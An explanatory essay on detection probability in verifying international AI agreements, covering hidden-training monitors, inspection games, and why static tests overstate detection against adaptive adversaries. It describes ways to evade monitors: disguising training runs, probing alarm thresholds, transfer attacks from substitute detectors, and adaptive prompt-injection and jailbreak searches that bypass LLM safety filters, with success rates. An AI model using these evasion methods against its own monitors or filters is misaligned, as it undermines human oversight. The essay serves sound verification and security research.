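# Adaptive adversaries and why static tests overstate detection probability

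## Detection probability and the verification of AI agreements

Detection probability is the chance that a verification method raises an alarm when someone breaks the rule it checks. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around it, and researchers now apply the idea to possible international agreements on artificial intelligence. Such agreements would limit what states and companies may do with large computing centres, and every party would want to know how likely it is that violations by the others would be detected. Testers usually estimate this probability by staging violations and counting how many the method catches.

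In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would need such a number. It bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. That limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and people may keep using existing models. Scher and his co-authors concede that the draft has no political backing so far. However, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

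Suppose the treaty is in force, and an operator (the monitored party, here a data centre owner) declares that its chips only run finished models for users. The verifier, which checks whether operators comply, has a monitor whose makers say it catches 98% of hidden training runs. Anyone relying on that figure should first ask who hid the training runs in the test that produced it.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to distinguish training runs from all others. It uses readings that graphics chips (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) report about themselves once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Its accuracy, the share of all runs it sorted correctly, whether training or not, was 98.2%. It recognised 98.9% of the training runs.

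Rahman and Tajdari created the disguises themselves. Of the 867 training runs in their collection, 421 are disguised. Some pad the work with idle time, some mix training with serving users, and some imitate cryptocurrency mining. The paper presents the 98.2% in one place as a result for the whole collection and in another as a baseline without adversaries. On either reading, nobody with a forbidden project to protect tried to beat the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari took this problem more seriously than most. They ran five rounds in which new disguises exploited the previous classifier's weaknesses, and they invite outsiders to try their own, but the 98.2% still describes a fixed collection of runs.

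### Alarms, false alarms and thresholds

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) pairs detection probability with false alarm probability, the chance that the data indicate missing nuclear material when nobody has diverted any. A detection probability is meaningful only at a stated false-alarm rate, which for an AI monitor is the share of compliant cases that raise an alarm.

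Detection probability and false-alarm probability are tied together because most monitors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which that score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more honest work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, for example, outputs a probability that a chip is training. They suggest that a regulator hunting for covert training might set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a company renting out chips would set it higher to avoid accusing its customers. The IAEA handles this tradeoff by fixing the false-alarm probability before it runs its statistical tests, generally at a small value such as 1%.

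A detection rate is of little use on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. Three monitors watch the same 100 hidden training runs and 10,000 honest workloads.

| Monitor | Alarms among 100 hidden training runs | Alarms among 10,000 honest workloads | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 9,800 | 98% | 98% | 1% |
| B | 98 | 300 | 98% | 3% | 25% |
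| C | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

Monitor A detects 98% of violations, but it also raises an alarm for 98% of honest workloads, so inspectors who followed its alarms would find violations no more often than inspectors who picked sites at random. Monitor B has a false-alarm rate close to the 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari measured, yet three in four of its alarms send inspectors to the wrong place. Monitor C misses more violations, but nine in ten of its alarms are real. The last column also depends on how common cheating is. If there were one hidden run among the 10,000 honest workloads instead of 100, monitor B would still produce 300 false alarms and at most one real one.

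A rate also needs a unit of time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting training from power-meter readings, with the false-alarm rate set at 1% for each five-minute stretch. A day has 288 such stretches, so an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day if every alarm counted. This is why the paper also gives results for a whole day of observation at a stricter rate of 0.1% per run.

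### Strategies, static tests and adaptive adversaries

A cheater is an operator who breaks the rule and hides the violation, and a strategy is one way of doing both. The IAEA's glossary lists several strategies as concealment methods. A state might borrow nuclear material from another facility while inspectors are present, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies.

The agency's own sampling formula shows how much hangs on the choice. Inspectors who want to find out whether material has gone missing from a store of *N* similar containers, and who accept a probability *β* of missing the theft, measure

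*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

of them, where *D* is the smallest number of containers a cheater would have to empty to get the amount in question. With 1,000 containers, ten of which would have to be emptied, and a 10% chance of a miss, the answer is 206 containers. The detection probability is then 90%, provided that the instruments never err. But a cheater could instead take a tenth of the contents from each of 100 containers. The sample would now almost certainly include one of them, and everything would turn on whether the instrument notices a container that is nine-tenths full. If it does not, the 90% is gone, although the inspectors have done exactly what they planned. The glossary makes the same caveat: the detection probability that inspectors achieve can fall below the one they planned for, because it also depends on how well the measurement identifies a tampered item.

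A detection probability depends on both the detection method and the cheater's strategy, so a test result depends on which strategies the testers tried. A static test uses violations fixed in advance, without regard to how the detector works. An adaptive adversary chooses a strategy after learning about the detector. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. Static attacks use fixed templates that take no account of the defence, while adaptive attackers watch how their attempts fare against it and revise them. A defence that did well against the fixed templates could fail once the attacker began revising. The same should be expected of monitors, if only because a monitor's average detection rate over a set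 of strategies is never lower than its rate against the strategy it detects least often.

### How training differs from inference

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model. During inference, the chips pass the input forward through the model once for each piece of output. During training, they also pass data forward, but then they compare the result with the desired one, work backwards through the model to find how each of its internal numbers should change, and update those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, so a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model on the same data. A cheater cannot train without this extra arithmetic, which uses energy.

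Large training runs also draw power in a regular cycle. Many chips compute at the same time, exchange their results, then start the next step together, and they draw more power while computing than while communicating. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this cycle repeats about once a second and shows up in the power draw of the whole data centre. Inference has no such cycle, because the software that serves users adds and removes requests at every step. Measurements closer to the chip show finer detail. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200, a common AI chip, ten million times a second, and found training especially easy to recognise by the moment when it updates the model.

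An operator who knows that the verifier is looking for a periodic signal can disrupt it. Kimpson and colleagues consider tricks such as inserting idle time between steps and varying the amount of work per step, and they stress that these reduce the cheater's speed, learning efficiency or both. The signal can also cause false alarms, because other work with a similar cycle can produce it.

Scher and his co-authors start chip monitoring under their treaty by distinguishing training from inference, but that distinction may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical traces of the two could grow more alike. It also warns that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing during inference, which a rule about training would not cover. Better monitors could help with the first problem, but the second would need a different rule.

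### Six proposed layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each a largely self-contained method to be used alongside others. A full layer has to check that declared work took place as declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no secret data centres exist. Only the third check could catch an operator who declares inference but also trains a model without declaring it.

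Three of the layers are technical:

- Security features inside the AI chips could make each chip keep a signed record of what it ran. This gives the closest view, but the verifier has to trust chips that sit in the operator's building and may come from a supplier it distrusts. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken such features in the products of leading companies, and fixing a design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.
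- Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with what the declared work should produce. The strongest versions require a redesign of the hardware next to the chips.
- Analog sensors would record physical quantities such as power use. Trusted computers would re-run random pieces of the declared work, and the verifier would check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that the sensors imply. Estimates made from outside the chip are imprecise, so a small violation could disappear in the margin of error.

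The other three rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations, interviews might expose inconsistent stories, and national intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the operator's cooperation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, since they need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the credits of OpenAI's GPT-4, and that many people might be hard to keep quiet. But they add that a violator could confine the work to a small, closely watched group, and that automation of AI research may further reduce the number of people needed.

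The monitor in the opening example performs workload classification, which uses coarse readings such as power to sort work into training and inference. Baker and colleagues list this method as merely supplementary, not as one of the six, because it is too coarse to complete any of the four tasks. Rahman and Tajdari consider it more useful and offer their results as evidence for a layer of built-in monitoring. Which view is right depends partly on the rule being verified. Coarse readings can help a great deal in verifying a ban on large training runs, where the question is whether training is going on, but verifying a rule about which data a developer may train on requires far more information.

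Baker and colleagues write that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. They propose a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, including circumvention tactics, but they base these answers on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. For the hardware, they recommend pilot programmes, then attempts by world-class attackers to break the result, and only then mass production. Few people were working on the technology even a year later, when *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers.

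The early detection figures come from laboratories because no treaty is in force, so there is no history of violations from which to calculate a rate. Even a working regime would record only the violations it caught, not the ones it missed. Researchers therefore have to stage a known number of violations, and so far they have done this on a small scale or in simulation. Gargiulo recorded 930 five-second traces from one chip, plus 680 more with disguises. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, whereas Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips running for months. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of a whole data centre. They also had to build their own model of honest inference, so both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate are synthetic.

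In all three projects, the people who built the detector also devised the disguises. They know the detector best, which gives them an advantage in evading it. But the tests cover only the disguises that a few researchers thought of and had time to try. Gargiulo tried four strategies, Kimpson and colleagues tried eight, and Rahman and Tajdari tried twenty families of strategies. The percentages apply to a new disguise only to the extent that it resembles one already tested.

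## Average and worst-case detection probability

A detector can be much better at catching one strategy than another. Write *d*(*s*) for the detection probability when the cheater uses strategy *s*, with the alarm threshold, and therefore the false-alarm rate, kept fixed. Testers who give strategy *s* a share *w*(*s*) of their staged violations will measure, apart from luck, the weighted average

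static rate = Σ *w*(*s*) × *d*(*s*).

A cheater who knows the detector, and who cares above all about staying hidden, will pick the strategy with the lowest *d*(*s*). Against this cheater the verifier has only the worst-case detection probability,

worst case = min *d*(*s*),

where the minimum runs over all the strategies that the cheater can carry out and afford.

Suppose there are four strategies, W to Z, and the testers mostly used the ones that the detector handles well:

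| Strategy | Detection probability | Share of the test | Contribution to detections | Contribution to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.98 | 50% | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| X | 0.95 | 30% | 0.285 | 0.015 |
| Y | 0.90 | 15% | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Z | 0.30 | 5% | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The testers would report a detection rate of 92.5%, so anyone relying on the test would expect a cheater to escape 7.5% of the time. A cheater who knows about Z faces a detection rate of 30% and so escapes 70% of the time.

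Nearly half of the misses come from Z, although it makes up only a twentieth of the test. Testers who break their results down by strategy would see this, and would also see how little data they have on Z. In a test with 400 staged violations, only 20 would use Z. If the detector catches six of those, the true detection rate for Z could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 52%.

The static rate also changes with the test mix, even if the detector doesn't. Equal shares for the four strategies would give 78%, and testers who never thought of Z would report 96%. For a given detector, the minimum depends only on which strategies are in the set, so a designer who cares about it will set different priorities. Raising the rate for W from 98% to 100% adds one point to the static rate but does nothing against the informed cheater. Raising the rate for Z from 30% to 60% doubles the worst-case rate,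 though it adds only 1.5 points to the static rate.

The average detection probability across a set of strategies can never be below the minimum, because every number in the average is at least as large as the minimum. The two are equal only if every strategy in the test has the lowest detection probability. This happens when the testers use only the strategy that the detector catches least often, or when the detector catches all the strategies equally often.

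A cheater may have a strategy that the testers never tried. The lowest detection rate in a test is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case detection probability, as long as a real cheater could use the strategy that produced it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this problem in the defence of image classifiers against manipulated pictures, where an attacker needs only one successful attack but a defender must show that none can succeed.

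### When the worst case is the right figure

Planning for 30% instead of 92.5% makes sense only if four things are true:

1. The cheater can choose how to commit and hide the violation.
2. The cheater learns enough about the detector to choose well.
3. The cheater can afford the weak strategy.
4. Breaking the rule in this way still pays.

People also break rules unintentionally. Passengers who own a monthly ticket sometimes leave it at home, as Avenhaus notes in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004). In a data centre, an engineer might label a training job as inference by mistake. Nobody is looking for the detector's weak spot in such cases, so the average detection probability is the right figure, provided that its weights match how often each kind of mistake occurs. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) similarly separates inspection games, which are mathematical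 models of a verifier and a possible violator, from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where no adversary acts strategically. Even in production control, though, some analysts prefer the worst-case figure and plan their checks as if equipment would fail in the most damaging way.

A verifier may well face both careless and deliberate violations. If nine in ten were careless and distributed like the test mix, and one in ten came from an informed cheater, the detector would catch 86% of all violations but only 30% of the deliberate ones, which are probably the ones the agreement exists to prevent.

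A cheater who knows nothing about the detector has to guess, and choosing among the four strategies with equal probability would give a 78% chance of detection. A cheater who wrongly believed W to be the safest would face 98%. The 30% rate therefore applies only to a cheater with good information. But a verifier can hardly rely on the cheater's ignorance when the parties have negotiated the procedures together. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the inspected party the safeguards procedures.

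Cheaters also learn by watching. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus says one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before any checks begin.

Suppose that strategy Z slows a hidden training run so badly that no real cheater could finish it. Z then drops out of the set, and the worst case is 90%. A static test that still includes Z can understate the detection probability. Testers who gave all four strategies equal shares would report 78%, although every feasible strategy faces at least a 90% chance of detection. If the other three keep their original proportions, the static rate drops below 90% once Z makes up more than about 9% of the test. This mistake is easy to make in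 a laboratory, where tripling the running time of a short job matters little. On thousands of chips, the same disguise would turn a four-month project into a year-long one.

Still, anyone who excludes a strategy as too expensive needs good evidence, because excluding Z triples the reported worst-case detection probability. Athalye and colleagues want defences to be evaluated under a realistic threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do, and they reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. A cost matters only if it is large compared with what a cheater would spend, and a government that wants a forbidden AI model might spend a great deal.

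The cheater must also expect to gain. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected violation and *L* the loss from a detected one, both compared with obeying the rule. The expected gain from strategy *s* is

(1 − *d*(*s*)) × *G* − *d*(*s*) × *L*,

which is positive only if *d*(*s*) is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). Avenhaus derives the same condition in terms of the probability of a miss. If the gain and the loss are equally large, the threshold is 50%. The static rate of 92.5% then suggests that nobody would cheat, but Z, at 30%, is well worth trying. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold falls to 20% and even Z does not pay.

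Whether a weak strategy undermines deterrence therefore depends on stakes that no test of the detector can measure. Avenhaus and Krieger call such quantities political parameters, in contrast to technical ones like detection probabilities.

The gain can also differ between strategies. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* models a state that decides how much to cheat, where more cheating increases both the gain and the chance of detection. The four strategies could involve the same tradeoff. Suppose the cheater loses 1 if caught, and an undetected attempt gains only 1 with Z, because it is so slow, but 20 with Y. The expected gain is 0.4 for Z and 1.1 for Y, so the cheater would choose Y and the verifier would catch 90% of the attempts. The minimum is still useful because it is a lower bound on the detection probability whatever the cheater's motives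 are. To rely on a higher figure, the verifier has to know what the cheater values.

Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists have often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that analysts can show that compliance is the state's best choice only by working out what the state would gain from a violation.

### One inspector and two sites

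So far the verifier has had one fixed detector, and only the cheater has had a choice. An inspector who can visit only one of two sites also has a choice, and then it matters who decides first. Suppose a cheater uses one of the sites for a forbidden activity, and an inspector who visits that site always detects it.

An inspector who is known to always visit site A catches nothing, because the cheater uses site B. If the inspector instead picks a site by tossing a fair coin, and keeps the result secret until the cheater has committed to a site, the chance of detection is one half at either site. This holds even if the cheater knows that the inspector is using a fair coin.

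No other way of choosing does better. If the inspector visits A with probability *p*, the detection probability is *p* at A and 1 − *p* at B. An informed cheater picks the site with the lower probability, and that lower probability is largest when *p* is one half. For example, an inspector who visits A 70% of the time has a worst-case detection probability of 30%.

A static test would not distinguish between these inspectors. If testers stage half of their violations at each site, the inspector who always goes to A and the one who tosses a coin both catch 50% of them on average. Their worst-case detection probabilities are 0% and 50%, respectively.

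The general result behind this is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to games in which two players each have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. If both may choose at random, then

max over the inspector's plans of the (min over the cheater's plans) = min over the cheater's plans of the (max over the inspector's plans),

where a plan is a set of probabilities for the options and the quantity in question is the chance of detection. Without random choice the two sides differ as much as they possibly can. An inspector who has to show a fixed choice first catches nothing, while an inspector who sees the cheater's choice first catches everything. With random choice both sides equal one half.

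The theorem shows that an inspector with a single visit cannot guarantee better than a one-half chance of detection, because if the cheater also tosses a coin, no inspection plan succeeds more than half the time. It also means that the inspector loses nothing by publishing the probabilities in advance, which is convenient for a treaty because its parties will want to know the rules. The proposal by Baker and colleagues to re-run random pieces of the declared work also relies on randomness, since the operator cannot tell beforehand which pieces the verifier will check. A verifier with a single fixed detector has nothing to randomise, so the worst case in the four-strategy example remains 30%.

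An even coin toss is best only if the sites are alike. Suppose a visit has a 90% chance of detecting a violation at A but only a 30% chance at B, perhaps because B is larger. An even toss then gives a detection probability of 45% at A and 15% at B, so the cheater uses B. Because inspections at B are weaker, the inspector does best to visit B three times as often as A, which makes the probability 22.5% at both.

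Some inspectors can also divide their effort between two sites. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that the inspector should concentrate on one site picked at random if each additional unit of effort adds more detection than the one before, and split the effort evenly if each adds less. Suppose the full effort detects 90% of violations at a site. Choosing the site by coin toss then gives each violation a 45% chance of detection. If half the effort still detects 70%, an even split is better, because every violation faces a 70% chance of detection and the inspector doesn't need to keep the plan secret. If half the effort detects only 20%, the coin toss is better.

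### Inspections over time

The mathematics of inspection grew out of arms control in the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) began with the problem that a violator may lower the chance of detection by tampering with the items the inspector samples from. In his game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The operator sees each inspection as it happens and may violate the rule in one period.

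Two periods and one inspection are enough to show how much this last detail changes. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the operator complies. Let *p* be the probability of an inspection in the first period. If the operator violates at once, the inspector's expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the operator waits, there are two possibilities:

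- The inspector comes in the first period. The only inspection is now gone, and the operator can safely violate in the second.
- The inspector does not come. The inspection is then certain to fall in the second period, so the operator complies.

If the operator waits, the inspector's expected score is therefore −*p*. The best *p* is one third, which makes the two scores equal. Setting *p* to one half would be worse, because an operator who waits could then violate undetected half the time instead of a third of the time.

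The patient operator in this game never risks detection, because it violates only after seeing that the inspection has been used. The inspector can only make such opportunities rarer. The operator has this advantage because it is free to drop the plan. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, discuss a version in which a smuggler has to act on a fixed number of days. With *k* inspections and *l* smuggling attempts over *n* days, the inspector can expect *kl*/*n* catches. One inspection over two days therefore catches a single attempt half the time, as with the two sites, and seeing the inspections does not help the smuggler.

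Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a more general form of Dresher's game, in which the operator may violate several times and the rewards may differ. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect now with probability

*p* = *S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *S*(*n*, *m*), where *S*(*n*, *m*) = Σ *C*(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *m*.

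Here *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and *b* is the penalty for a detected violation as a multiple of the reward for a successful one. For two periods, one inspection and *b* = 1, the formula again gives one third. If the penalty is eight times the reward, it gives one tenth, because a small risk is enough to discourage an early violation and the inspector can save the visit for the second period. If detection ends the game but brings no further penalty, *b* is zero and every schedule is equally likely. An inspector with two visits in ten months would then draw one of the 45 possible schedules at random, and a violation planned for a given month would have a one-in-five chance of being detected.

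The formula does not include the number of violations the operator has already committed or still intends to commit. An inspector can therefore use it in practice, because inspectors normally do not learn about violations that happen when nobody is inspecting.

Both sides usually lose when an inspector catches a violation, because the operator faces sanctions and the inspector has failed to prevent the breach. Michael Maschler took account of this in 1966 and let the inspector commit publicly to a random schedule, using a "roulette wheel" or similar device with probabilities that the operator can check. Von Stengel extended the result to several violations. The inspector uses the same probabilities as without the commitment, at which the operator gains nothing from violating now instead of waiting. A slightly higher probability would make violating now the worse option, so the operator complies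 for as long as inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes violate.

This form of deterrence has two weaknesses. First, an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to save the visit, so the commitment has to be binding. Second, the operator violates freely once the inspections run out, which still happens a third of the time in the example with two periods and equal penalty and reward. Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could instead set an overall inspection frequency, with a public random device, rather than a fixed number of visits, so that the operator would never know that the last inspection had passed.

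These games mostly assume that an inspection at the right time always succeeds. A monitor that reads power or temperature is less reliable, and it also produces false alarms. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) accounts for such errors by treating inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. False alarms harm both sides, so one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss and the minimax theorem does not apply directly. False alarms can also change the inspector's best plan. Avenhaus and Krieger present a game with two periods and one inspection, which Canty and colleagues solved in 2001. The operator makes its plan at the start and cannot react to the inspector. The inspector should choose each period half the time if there are no false alarms, but should choose the earlier inspection more than half the time if there are,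 because an operator who plans a late violation already risks a harmful false alarm before committing it.

### The best disguise for each case

A strategy that usually fails may still work in particular cases. One hidden training run may be easy to disguise with idle time, while another passes more easily when the operator mixes it with ordinary work for users. Take five hidden runs and a detector that always gives the same result for the same data:

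| Hidden run | Disguised with idle time | Mixed with work for users | Better disguise for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | caught | missed |
| 2 | missed | caught | missed |
| 3 | caught | missed | missed |
| 4 | caught | caught | caught |
| 5 | caught | caught | caught |
| Detection rate | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A static test that uses both disguises equally often gives a detection probability of 70%. A cheater who always uses idle time, the better single disguise, is caught 60% of the time. A cheater who picks the better disguise for each run is caught only 40% of the time.

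Athalye and colleagues, whose own attacks defeated or weakened seven of nine published defences, recommend this last way of counting. Testers should run many attacks, take the most successful one for each image, and only then compute the average. With *d*(*a*, *x*) for the detection probability when the cheater applies disguise *a* to case *x*, the two calculations are related as follows:

average over *x* of min over *a* of *d*(*a*, *x*) ≤ min over *a* of the average over *x* of *d*(*a*, *x*).

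The left side is never larger than the right, because in each case the best disguise for that case works at least as well for the cheater as the disguise that is best on average. The two sides are equal if one disguise is best in every case.

Chance can make the per-case figure too low. Suppose a detector misses 10% of disguised runs at random, regardless of the disguise. If testers try five disguises on each run, at least one will go undetected for 41% of the runs, and the per-case figure will be 59%. But a cheater couldn't have known in advance which disguise would work, so the true figure is still 90%. Testers can avoid this error by repeating each combination of run and disguise often enough to estimate its detection probability, then taking the lowest estimate for each run. For two defences that rely on randomness, Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter standard, counting an attack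 as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

The per-case figure also depends on the cheater knowing more. To choose the right disguise for a particular run, an operator has to predict how the detector will react to that run. An operator with a copy of the detector could test disguises on it beforehand and reach the 40% in the table. One who knows only which disguise tends to work best would use idle time in every run and face a 60% chance of detection.

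## What the cheater knows about the detector

Since at least 2017, machine-learning researchers have been measuring how much attackers gain from knowing about a detector. Unlike treaty inspectors, they can test the same detector repeatedly against attackers who know more about it each time. Their detectors look for manipulated images or malicious text. A hidden training run is probably harder to reshape than a sentence, so the percentages they report do not apply to data centres, but the reasons behind those percentages largely do.

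### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined detectors of adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier gives them the wrong label. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that there is a detector and tries only to fool the classifier.
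- An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector it is and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine its output.

In a data centre, zero knowledge would mean that the operator is unaware of any monitoring, which is hard to imagine under a treaty. Anyone who has read Rahman and Tajdari's paper has something close to limited knowledge of their classifier. Perfect knowledge would require a copy of the classifier.

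Knowing a detector's design is different from being able to query it, which means submitting a case and seeing the response. An engineer with the blueprints might never get to test a disguise, while a thief with a sealed copy of the monitor could test thousands without knowing how it works. Queries also differ in how much they reveal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who see only a system's final output, those who also see its numerical scores, and those who can look inside it. A score is more useful than a verdict because it shows whether a change helped, even when the verdict stays the same.

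An operator who sees only whether a detector raises an alarm can still work out a simple secret. Suppose the operator knows everything about a power monitor except its alarm threshold, which lies between 0 and 1. Testing a signal of strength 0.5 shows which half of the range contains the threshold, another test shows which quarter, and ten tests narrow it down to about a thousandth of the range.

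### Kerckhoffs's principle and the habits of known attacks

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should need to stay secret. Security researchers now apply this principle to all kinds of systems. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume that attackers know the design and have plenty of computing power. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

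There are practical reasons for this pessimism. Many people have to know a system's design to build, install and repair it, and replacing the design can take years, whereas only a few people need the key, and they can replace it in minutes.

A trained detector often has no secret key. Its makers supply examples of honest and dishonest cases, and training adjusts its parameters until it can tell them apart. The detector can rely on any feature that differs between the two sets, even one that a violation doesn't require. A detector trained on known attacks may therefore learn the habits of the people who devised them. A cheater who knows this can avoid those habits and still commit the violation.

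Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that relied on a statistical difference between manipulated and ordinary pictures, using images of handwritten digits. They found that the difference came from the edges, which are nearly always blank in that collection of digits and which the usual attacks altered slightly. In colour photographs, which have no blank edges, they found no detectable difference.

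Text filters have a similar weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that filters trained on typical injections respond to commanding language and can miss the same request in other words. More training data does not necessarily help. The paper reports that after a model was trained on attacks from an automated attacker, most of which followed just two patterns, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

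Someone monitoring AI chips needs to know which features a hidden training run cannot do without, such as the extra arithmetic of the backward pass. A classifier trained on a few hundred disguised runs could come to rely on that arithmetic, or on something a cheater could change, such as the exact length of the idle gaps in a researcher's test script.

### Ten detectors of manipulated images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They also measured how much an attacker had to change each picture, because a detector that cannot stop attacks might still force changes large enough for people to notice.

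The detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of attacks on digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but none when the attacker had perfect knowledge. It also made the attacker's work only slightly harder, raising the average change to a picture from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%. (The unit is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes.) On photographs, for which Grosse and colleagues had claimed nothing, catching 70% of attacks by unaware attackers meant raising a false alarm for 40% of ordinary pictures.

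Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their makers believed, even against zero-knowledge attackers. Attackers with perfect knowledge could evade all ten. Against them, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple pictures.

The poor results against zero-knowledge attackers are a warning about static tests in particular, because these attackers didn't try to evade the detector. A detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger method, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

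The most resistant detector ran each picture through the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It caught 60% of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, but their next attack succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, that attack needed changes about five times as large as without a detector, although people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

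### Transfer from a substitute

An attacker who has no copy of the detector can build a substitute. This works because a picture that fools one model often fools another, even one that someone else trained on different data, an effect called transfer. Carlini and Wagner split a set of training pictures in half and gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. The attacker trained a separate version of Grosse's detector, altered pictures to fool it, and tried the same pictures on the defender's version. They worked 98% of the time. The detector had caught 98.5% of attacks from someone unaware of it, but it stopped only about 2% from an attacker who knew how it was built and trained but had no access to it.

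Without the original, the attack needed an average change of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 that sufficed with perfect knowledge. The detector accounted for little of this, because the same kind of attack needed a change of 5.1 even when there was no detector. For a treaty, this suggests that an operator working from a substitute would have to disguise a training run more heavily, and probably slow it down more, to be reasonably sure of escaping detection.

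Substitutes can work with very little data. One of the ten detectors compares each new picture with its training pictures. An attacker who had only 5% of the data evaded it with changes no larger than an attacker with perfect knowledge needed.

A data-centre operator would be well placed to build a substitute. It owns the right chips, can record its own honest work and training runs, and can follow a published method. The verifier could make this harder by training the detector on data from machines the operator cannot imitate, but the operator knows its own machines better than anyone else.

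### Twelve defences for language models

The same pattern appeared eight years later in language models. In a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, using several methods that revise failed attempts based on the response.

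Four of the 12 are stand-alone filters, which flag text that looks like an attack. They are the closest equivalent to a treaty monitor. The table shows the results when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text from a public collection. The adaptive search could make up to 800 attempts per task and received the filter's score after each one.

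| Filter | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

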